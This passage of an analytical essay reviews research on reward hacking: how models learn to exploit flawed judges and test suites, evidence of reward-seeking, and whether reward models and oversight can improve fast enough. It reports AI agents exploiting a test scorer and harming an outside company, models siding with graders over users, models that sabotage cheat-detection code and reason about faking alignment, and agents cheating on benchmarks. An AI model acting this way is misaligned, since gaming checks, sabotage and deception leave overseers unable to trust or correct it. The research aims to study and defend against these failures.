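This was proxy exploitation on a much larger scale than a program with a tampered timer, and it harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. But the 58 percent of agents involved (700 of 1,200) isn't comparable to the earlier exploitation rates, because the agents were in contact and one agent's idea could spread to hundreds of others. They may be better counted as one case than as 700. A single incident also can't show whether the cause was the agents' capability, their training, or an evaluation that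 let them communicate. Anthropic has since published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, that cites incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as a source of increased uncertainty.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A system could do this because it pursues high scores for their own sake, or because it treats passing the test as its assigned task and tries to find out what counts as passing.

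## Does the trained model itself pursue the score?

What agents like those in the Hugging Face incident will do in a new situation depends on what training taught them, and forecasts of exploitation often run together three claims about that:

- *Selection.* Training makes behaviour more common if it scored well.
- *Evaluator modelling.* The model has learned what its evaluator accepts, as distinct from what the task requires.
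- *Reward-seeking.* The model uses this knowledge to aim for high scores, even in situations unlike its training.

Suppose a company trains a programming model against a test suite with a bug that passes any program returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A customer then uses the model to write code, and the customer's AI reviewer grades that code.

| If this is all that's true | What the model does for the customer | What happens if the company fixes the bug and retrains |
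|---|---|---|
| Selection | Returns the object when the work resembles its training, even if this earns nothing | It stops, unless training stumbles on another exploit |
| Evaluator modelling as well | Can work out what the reviewer overlooks, but may not use it | It stops, but can still recognize other flaws |
| Reward-seeking as well | Does whatever it expects the reviewer to approve | It behaves well wherever it expects honest work to score best |

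### Which exploits training reinforces

Selection implies a numerical prediction that could have failed. Training can reinforce an exploit only when the model produces it and the judge accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplies the rates of these two events and calls the result *exposure*. With 256 answers per training step, an exploit that appears in 2 percent of answers and fools the judge 60 percent of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5 percent of answers and fools the judge 95 percent of the time earns about one. The more common exploit should take hold first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

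They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accepted absurd answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The model rarely wrote such answers by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data containing small amounts of 14 of these patterns. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The researchers then ran six more experiments in which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different patterns. They recorded their predictions before training, and the predictions based on exposure were correct every time.

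The calculation doesn't include the model's knowledge or goals. It also doesn't explain where exploits come from, since the researchers planted these, and three control runs without them showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A model that understood its judge might produce working exploits that nobody planted, which would raise their exposure.

The model learned to exploit the judge only on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets a boost of about 2.5 units. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. So training reinforces a successful exploit far more strongly on problems the model can rarely solve. Roth and colleagues found that trained models exploited harder games more often, while here difficulty affects what a model learns during training.

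### Finding a bias and using it

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish how soon a model finds a judge's bias from how fast it then exploits that bias. They built a judge with a known flaw by adding a bonus to an ordinary AI judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks. Exploitation appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and task set, starting between steps 68 and 478.

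The model found a bias sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers and below 1 if it is more common in bad ones. These are the results for the instruction-following tasks:

| Feature the judge favoured | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which exploitation began |
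|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Early answers that praised themselves were usually poor, so rewarding quality discouraged self-praise. The three runs on healthcare tasks showed the same relation. But six runs is a small sample, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how common a feature is initially, which Lyu and colleagues found to matter a great deal.

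Once exploitation had begun, it spread quickly in every run except the one with the format bias. The researchers suspected that the format was hard for the model to produce. When they asked for each feature directly, the model produced the required format 66 percent of the time and each of the other three features at least 95 percent of the time. A more capable model would presumably have exploited the format bias faster. This is the most direct support so far for the idea that capability helps a system carry out an exploit, but "finding" an exploit here means only that a behaviour became common, which doesn't require the model to notice the judge's bias.

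### Turner's objection

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training on reward doesn't generally produce reward-seekers. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations in the robot's network that led up to it, which were mostly for recognizing rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. Later the robot learns that the button changes its behaviour. Turner asks why it would then want to press the button itself, since its training has reinforced dealing with rubbish but never thinking about the button. The robot even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about pressing buttons, and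 less rubbish would reach the bin.

Turner argues that agents need not want reward even though training selects for those that get a lot of it. He compares this to evolution, which selected for passing on genes yet produced people who care about many other things. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then robots that want reward, the goal or red objects all score the same.

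His argument is right about what follows from selection alone, and it fits the boat, which could learn to circle without any concept of a score. Hard-coding the answers to a test doesn't show that a model seeks reward either, since training may simply have made that habit common.

### Where reward and task come apart

The red-object argument requires reward and task completion to coincide throughout training. A researcher who replied under the essay called this an extremely strong condition. If the two sometimes diverge, a system that understands its situation will get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour choosing actions for their expected reward. Proxy exploitation happens exactly where the two diverge, so the reply is especially relevant to flawed proxies.

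But it doesn't settle the matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training tasks have faulty tests that reject honest solutions and accept some exploit. A model that always does the task passes 950. A perfect reward-seeker passes all 1,000, but so does a model that does the task and has learned a trick for each fault, without pursuing reward in general. Such tricks are easy to learn if the same three faults keep recurring. If all 50 faults are different and each appears once, a model can't learn the tricks one by one, and only a more general strategy, such as working out what the tests accept, will earn the extra reward. On this reasoning, the pressure towards reward-seeking depends on how varied the flaws in training are, as well as how many there are.

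The other weak point is that Turner's robot has no thoughts about reward when training begins. A language model has already learned about rewards, graders and test suites from text, so it can reason about them from the first step, and training can reinforce that reasoning if it leads to higher reward. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case. He has since accepted the point and thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, although he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

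### Probing what a model knows about its tests

Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest in their survey that learning shortcuts teaches a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. Beigi and colleagues call this ability PRIME (Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation) and looked for it in programming models they trained on tests with three known loopholes.

To measure it, they showed a model a task and a finished program and asked three questions. Does the program solve the task? Would it pass a limited set of tests? If it would pass the tests without solving the task, how would it do so? The model saw no test results. Two AI judges scored its replies from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of known exploits for which the model got at least 4 on all three questions. The table shows probe scores at the end of training for models of different sizes.

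| Parameters | Probe score | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as threshold-like. The jump between the two smaller models is large, but three sizes are too few to show where a threshold lies or whether the change is abrupt. The difference between the two larger models is less certain. The study reports the same 0.62 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without instruction tuning, and 0.74 for the version with it. The 14-billion-parameter model was instruction-tuned, so part of its lead may come from the tuning rather than its size.

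Within a run, the 14-billion-parameter model first became able to assess whether a program was correct (around step 27), then to predict what the tests would accept (step 47), and then to explain how an exploit worked (step 103). All three abilities came before sustained exploitation. In one sequence of examples, the model returned the always-equal object at step 40 and mistook it for a correct solution. By step 140, it acknowledged that it wasn't solving the problem, noted that the tests would accept the answer anyway, and submitted it. So the model used the exploit before recognizing it as one, as we would expect from selection, and recognized it before using it heavily.

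At about step 180, when 40 percent of its solutions were exploits, the researchers copied the model and continued training under different rewards. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the third. When they switched to the complete tests, exploitation fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but the probe score stayed at about 0.73. They then brought back the flawed tests, and exploitation passed 25 percent after 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

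Selection alone could explain that quick return, because an exploit that still appears in 3 percent of answers and almost always passes the tests is rewarded often. The steady probe score is better evidence that the model retained its understanding, since it measures the knowledge separately from the behaviour.

Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct also shows that a model can know how to exploit tests without consistently doing so. It had the highest probe score in the comparison, 0.82, but exploited the tests at a rate of only 0.48, lower than the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues think its safety behaviour partly suppresses exploitation without removing the understanding behind it. This is only one model, and it differs from the others in many ways, but together with the switch to complete tests, it counts against Dung's tacit premise that systems use the exploits they find.

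The understanding seems to contribute to exploitation. Removing the patterns of internal activity associated with it lowered the exploitation rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary programming questions fell only from 61 to 59 percent. The model also failed more tasks without exploiting them, so the intervention did more than remove exploits. The result supports evaluator modelling as a cause of exploitation, but a model can use information about its tests without pursuing reward in general.

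### When learned exploitation spreads

Beigi and colleagues also asked each saved version of their model questions unrelated to programming and found that misaligned answers became more common as the probe score rose. Both rose during training, so this is weak evidence that one leads to the other.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested the connection in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, through invented documents or a prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in some of the company's real programming environments, chosen because they were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the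 time. When asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in half its responses. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

The researchers then added a line to the training instructions saying, in effect, that cheating was acceptable here. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent.

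Selection of particular tricks can't explain the spread, since none of those tricks involved sabotaging research. Reward-seeking doesn't explain it well either, because sabotage and talk of hidden goals earned no reward. More likely, the model had learned from human text that cheating goes together with other bad conduct, so reinforcing forbidden cheating made it act more like the sort of character who cheats. Permitted cheating didn't imply that kind of character. This supports Turner's broader point, since rewarding nearly the same behaviour led to very different models. It also suggests that a model can learn something other than a narrow habit or a desire for reward. The experiment shows that cheating can spread to other misconduct, but not how often this happens in training that nobody has set up to produce it.

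### Changing what a model believes about its grader

We can't tell whether a model is seeking reward by watching it succeed in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Researchers had to move the coin to find out what the agent had learned.

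For a language model, the equivalent is to change what it believes the grader rewards. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, did this by fine-tuning models on invented documents. Suppose this training makes a model believe that graders prefer code without comments, and a user then asks for comments. A model that follows the user will write them, and a reward-seeker will leave them out.

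*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the test to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The model often sided with the grader over users or developers, and did so more as training went on. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. When the ordinary model believed that the grader wanted something, its behaviour shifted in that direction by 33 percent on average, compared with 86 percent for a version trained to exploit its rewards.

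This is the best evidence for reward-seeking, and it answers an objection to earlier work. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) drew attention to models that reason about how they are being evaluated. In the discussion of *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic objects that any capable language model will try to infer where its input came from, so such reasoning needn't reveal a special motive. That is fair about the reasoning itself, but a model that made inferences about graders without acting on them would have no reason to change its behaviour when its beliefs about them changed.

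The test does not show why a model sides with the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. The ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b also responded to the grader's preferences, so some of the effect may come from a general tendency to follow whatever standard seems to apply. The o3 results also come from versions that OpenAI never released. A commenter on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* noticed that the released o3 scored lower in that environment than a late training version and suggested safety training as the reason. Given the Llama result, it would be risky to assume that such training removed the underlying tendency.

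### What to expect in new situations

Selection has the strongest support, including predictions made in advance, so any forecast about training should start there. A developer can use exposure to estimate which known exploit will take hold first. Evaluator modelling has good support from programming models that learned from flawed tests. It changes the forecast for a repaired proxy, because a model that has stopped exploiting one flaw may still be able to recognize the next.

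The evidence for reward-seeking is strong enough to take it seriously in models after heavy reinforcement learning, but not to assume it in every trained model. In a reward-seeking model, the amount of exploitation will depend on what the model thinks its grader wants, which could raise or lower it. Ngo and colleagues warned that such a model may behave well only where it expects scrutiny. It may also be wrong about what the grader wants. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognizes a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but concludes that obeying them will score well.

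## Can the measure improve as fast as the optimizer?

Pan and colleagues kept each flawed reward fixed as they trained larger networks, but a company that trains models for customers has no reason to keep a flawed reward. It can train a better reward model, close a loophole once somebody notices it, or collect new judgements of its model's latest outputs. Dung's argument depends on systems getting better at exploiting their proxies faster than companies make such repairs, and he gives little evidence about either speed.

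### Larger reward models and more comparisons

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, larger reward models had a lower β, the coefficient for the later decline in gold score, but nearly the same α, the coefficient for the early gain. They interpret β as mostly reflecting errors on answers unlike the training data, so larger reward models apparently make fewer of those errors.

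Even a small fall in β is valuable. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the gold score's peak from a distance of about 10 from the starting policy to about 20. But the trend was roughly logarithmic, so each equal reduction in β required multiplying the reward model's size by the same factor.

Reward models of every size also improved with more data once they had more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, they were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Larger models generally improved faster past that point, but they didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach it. This last finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be specific to this set-up.

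Extra training on the same data was no substitute for more data. Four passes over a set of comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much better one. A developer can quickly add computing power to the optimizer, but new comparisons require somebody to judge new answers.

### Refreshing the reward model

Because reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar answers, many developers work in rounds. They optimize for a while, collect preferences on the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If a developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and all the rounds together give:

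gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

A single round would give d(α − β log d), so refreshing the reward model adds βd log k. With β = 0.3, d = 10 and k = 4, this is 0.3 × 10 × 1.39, or about 4.2. If α is 1, the final gold score rises from 3.1 to 7.3. (The numbers only illustrate the formula, since a real policy is unlikely to improve by seven standard deviations.)

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model is as good at judging the current policy as the original was at judging the starting policy. It also assumes that distances add up, so four moves of 2.5 take the policy a distance of 10 from its start. Taken literally, the formula predicts unlimited improvement with enough rounds. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short, but they didn't measure how short that is. Even where the formula holds, each additional round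 adds less improvement. In the example, going from one round to two adds 2.1, but going from four to eight, which takes four more rounds of preferences, adds only the same amount.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* describes an experiment with four rounds of RLHF, each with preferences on 1,000 prompts. The most successful version restarted from the original policy each round and trained the reward model on all the preferences so far. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive. A version that used only the newest preferences also beat the first round, so fresh data helps even when there isn't more of it. The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

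The version closest to Gao and colleagues' calculation, where each round continued from the previous policy, did worst. It overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover, partly because its answers had become less varied. This is evidence against the assumption that α and β stay constant, at least when an early round overoptimizes. The policy had 410 million parameters in every round, so the experiment shows that fresh preferences can help when the optimizer isn't becoming more capable between rounds.

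### Eight reward models and a set of known tricks

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether publicly available reward models could tell sound answers from deliberately flawed ones. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one sound and one flawed, so guessing would pick the sound answer half the time. For the legal and policy questions, two attorneys prepared the sound answers, and a language model rewrote each one to introduce a single fault while keeping its length and structure. Some of these rewrites removed caveats that the advice needed.

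| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | All pairs judged correctly | Pairs with caveats removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 | 70.0% | 74.3% |
| GRM | 3 | 74.2% | 21.4% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3 | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8 | 84.1% | 62.9% |
| FsfairX | 8 | 71.8% | 40.0% |
| InternLM2 | 20 | 79.9% | 77.1% |

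The largest model came third, behind one with 3 billion parameters. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who changed only the size, because these models also differ in their training data and the networks they started from. The two InternLM2 models are the fairest comparison. The larger one did better by ten points overall, but worse on two of the three kinds of fake or unsupported authority. So size probably helps, but a developer can't assume that a bigger reward model is more robust.

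Liu and colleagues also found a quick repair. A reward model of this type computes its score as a weighted sum of its final internal activations. The researchers took pairs where the model had scored the flawed answer higher, worked out how the activations for the two answers typically differed, and removed that pattern from the weights. This raised accuracy on the targeted kinds of fault by an average of 21 percentage points, without retraining. Someone still has to identify the fault and collect examples first, so the method speeds up only the repair.

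### Ensembles

A developer who doesn't know which fault a policy will exploit can train several reward models and look for disagreement among them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined each group's scores by using the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

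Suppose one answer gets a score of 1 from four of the models and a 6 from the fifth, which has a flaw. A second answer gets 1.5 from all five.

| Way of combining scores | Answer that fools one model | Answer all models agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0 | 1.5 |

Of the three methods, only the average rewards the exploit. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with the other two. When they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among annotators, the average did overoptimize. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

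All of these methods fail if the models share a flaw. If all five give the bad answer a 6, the average is 6, the lowest score is 6 and the variance is zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that this happens with reward models trained on human preferences. When an assistant was trained to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. A policy trained to be factually accurate wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. An ensemble prevented none of this, because every member scored these answers highly.

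Eisenstein and colleagues also showed that reward models share more errors when they start from the same pretrained network, as Coste and colleagues' did. Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better. On one summarization task, the summaries they selected beat the starting policy's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for an ordinary ensemble and 85 percent for a single model. But separate pretraining is expensive, and even these ensembles had the faults described above. Far from their training data, where a developer most needs the members to disagree, they can all be wrong in the same direction.

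### Penalties on drift

The KL penalty discourages drift from the starting policy but does not detect the proxy's errors. With a penalty weight of 0.2, an answer that has become 100 times likelier than it was under the starting policy loses 0.2 × log 100, or about 0.9 points of reward. With a weight of 0.01, it loses about 0.05.

In Coste and colleagues' experiments with mislabelled comparisons, a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization against a single reward model but left the policy considerably worse than it could have been. With a cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the policy's performance. This makes sense if the ensemble corrects errors that its members don't share and the penalty keeps the policy away from answers that they all misjudge.

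A penalty alone also blocks good changes. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early, and it guarantees little when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. More importantly here, it doesn't improve the proxy. To let a more capable policy learn more from the same reward model, a developer has to allow more drift, and the reward model still has its old errors.

### Automated repair

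The strongest recent evidence that repair could speed up comes from an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour. For all ten kinds, the top-ranked method reduced the misbehaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

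The study defined only one of the ten behaviours, reward hacking, as exploiting a proxy. The others were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation and concealing uncertainty. Sycophancy may result from training on people's approval, but the study measured sycophantic behaviour regardless of its cause.

The reward hacking result also has limits. The target model had only 2 billion parameters. The unseen benchmark used text adventures in which scoring points conflicted with acting ethically, which isn't quite the same as cheating on a test suite. The best method lowered the model's accuracy on school mathematics by 10 percentage points, and the study's check for lost capability didn't flag this because a drop had to be slightly larger to be detected reliably.

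The agents also changed the model, not the proxy. They made the model less inclined to use exploits, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If those tasks have flawed rewards, the later training could teach the model to use exploits again.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. So a weaker model can usefully correct a stronger one, at least when the two are close in capability and an audit already exists.

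The agents could themselves exploit a proxy, their benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### When people can't judge the answer

Optimists can point out that whatever makes a model better at exploiting checks should also make it better at building them. Larger reward models are more robust, and the automated researchers worked faster and more cheaply than people. Models can also help people check. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions by chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. These people did substantially better than either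 the assistant alone or people without it.

But each of these improvements used an independent source of correct answers. Gao and colleagues had a gold model, Liu and colleagues had attorneys, and the automated researchers had benchmarks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that such a source is necessary in one setting. Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of answer, only one of them correct, and its records don't show which. A correction based only on those records would have the same effect whichever kind is correct, so if it makes wrong answers rarer in one case, it makes correct answers rarer in the other. Adding a drift penalty doesn't help, because the penalty contains no information about correctness either.

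The paper's remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers by checking whether they are really correct. In an experiment with a language model, correctness fell as the verifier's reward rose, and a correction based on partial audits reversed the fall. The theorem concerns guarantees, so a developer with good background knowledge might still improve a proxy without audits. But the theorem supports Dung's worry about scientific papers that their readers can't follow. If nobody can audit these papers, a more capable model may propose a better check, but nobody can confirm that it is better.

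This problem is more serious for some kinds of work than for others. A program can verify a formal mathematical proof that no person could follow, and a chemist can test a predicted reaction without understanding the prediction. But when strategic advice takes years to show results, an audit may come too late to help. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability where feedback is harder to get, because some failures may appear only during work that lasts for days.

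### Comparing the two rates

To find out which side improves faster, researchers would have to vary the policy and the proxy separately. They could take the models and checks a developer used in successive years, train every model against every check, and judge the results by a standard not used in training. This table uses invented numbers to show the percentage of rewarded answers that are wrong.

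| | Year 1 check | Year 2 check | Year 3 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 model | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Year 2 model | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Year 3 model | 30 | 19 | 12 |

For any one check, exploitation rises as the models improve, as Dung's argument implies for a fixed proxy. It falls when the checks improve and the model stays the same. Users would experience the diagonal, where exploitation rises from 10 to 11 to 12 because the checks don't quite keep up with the models. Slightly better checks would reverse that trend without changing the pattern within any column.

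Nobody appears to have published such a table for successive generations of models and checks. The trends in companies' system cards roughly follow the diagonal, but the tests change along with the models. Gao and colleagues filled in a small version with two policy sizes and two reward model sizes. The larger reward model was harder to exploit, and the larger policy exploited no more than the smaller one, so the proxy would have kept up. But parameter counts don't measure how quickly a developer improves each side in practice.

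*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) comes closest to comparing the rates directly. It treats oversight as a contest between an overseer and the system it oversees, and gives each an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. Using four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code, it estimates how both ratings depend on general capability. For example, if the two sides started level and each step in general capability added 60 points to the overseer's rating and 100 to the other system's, then after both had gained ten steps the overseer would be 400 points behind and win about 9 percent of the time.

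Engels also models when oversight succeeds in a chain where each trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. But the ratings come from games with a definite winner, so they can't measure how well oversight works when nobody knows who won. Researchers could approximate that situation with questions whose answers they know but the overseers don't, and make the questions harder as the models improve.
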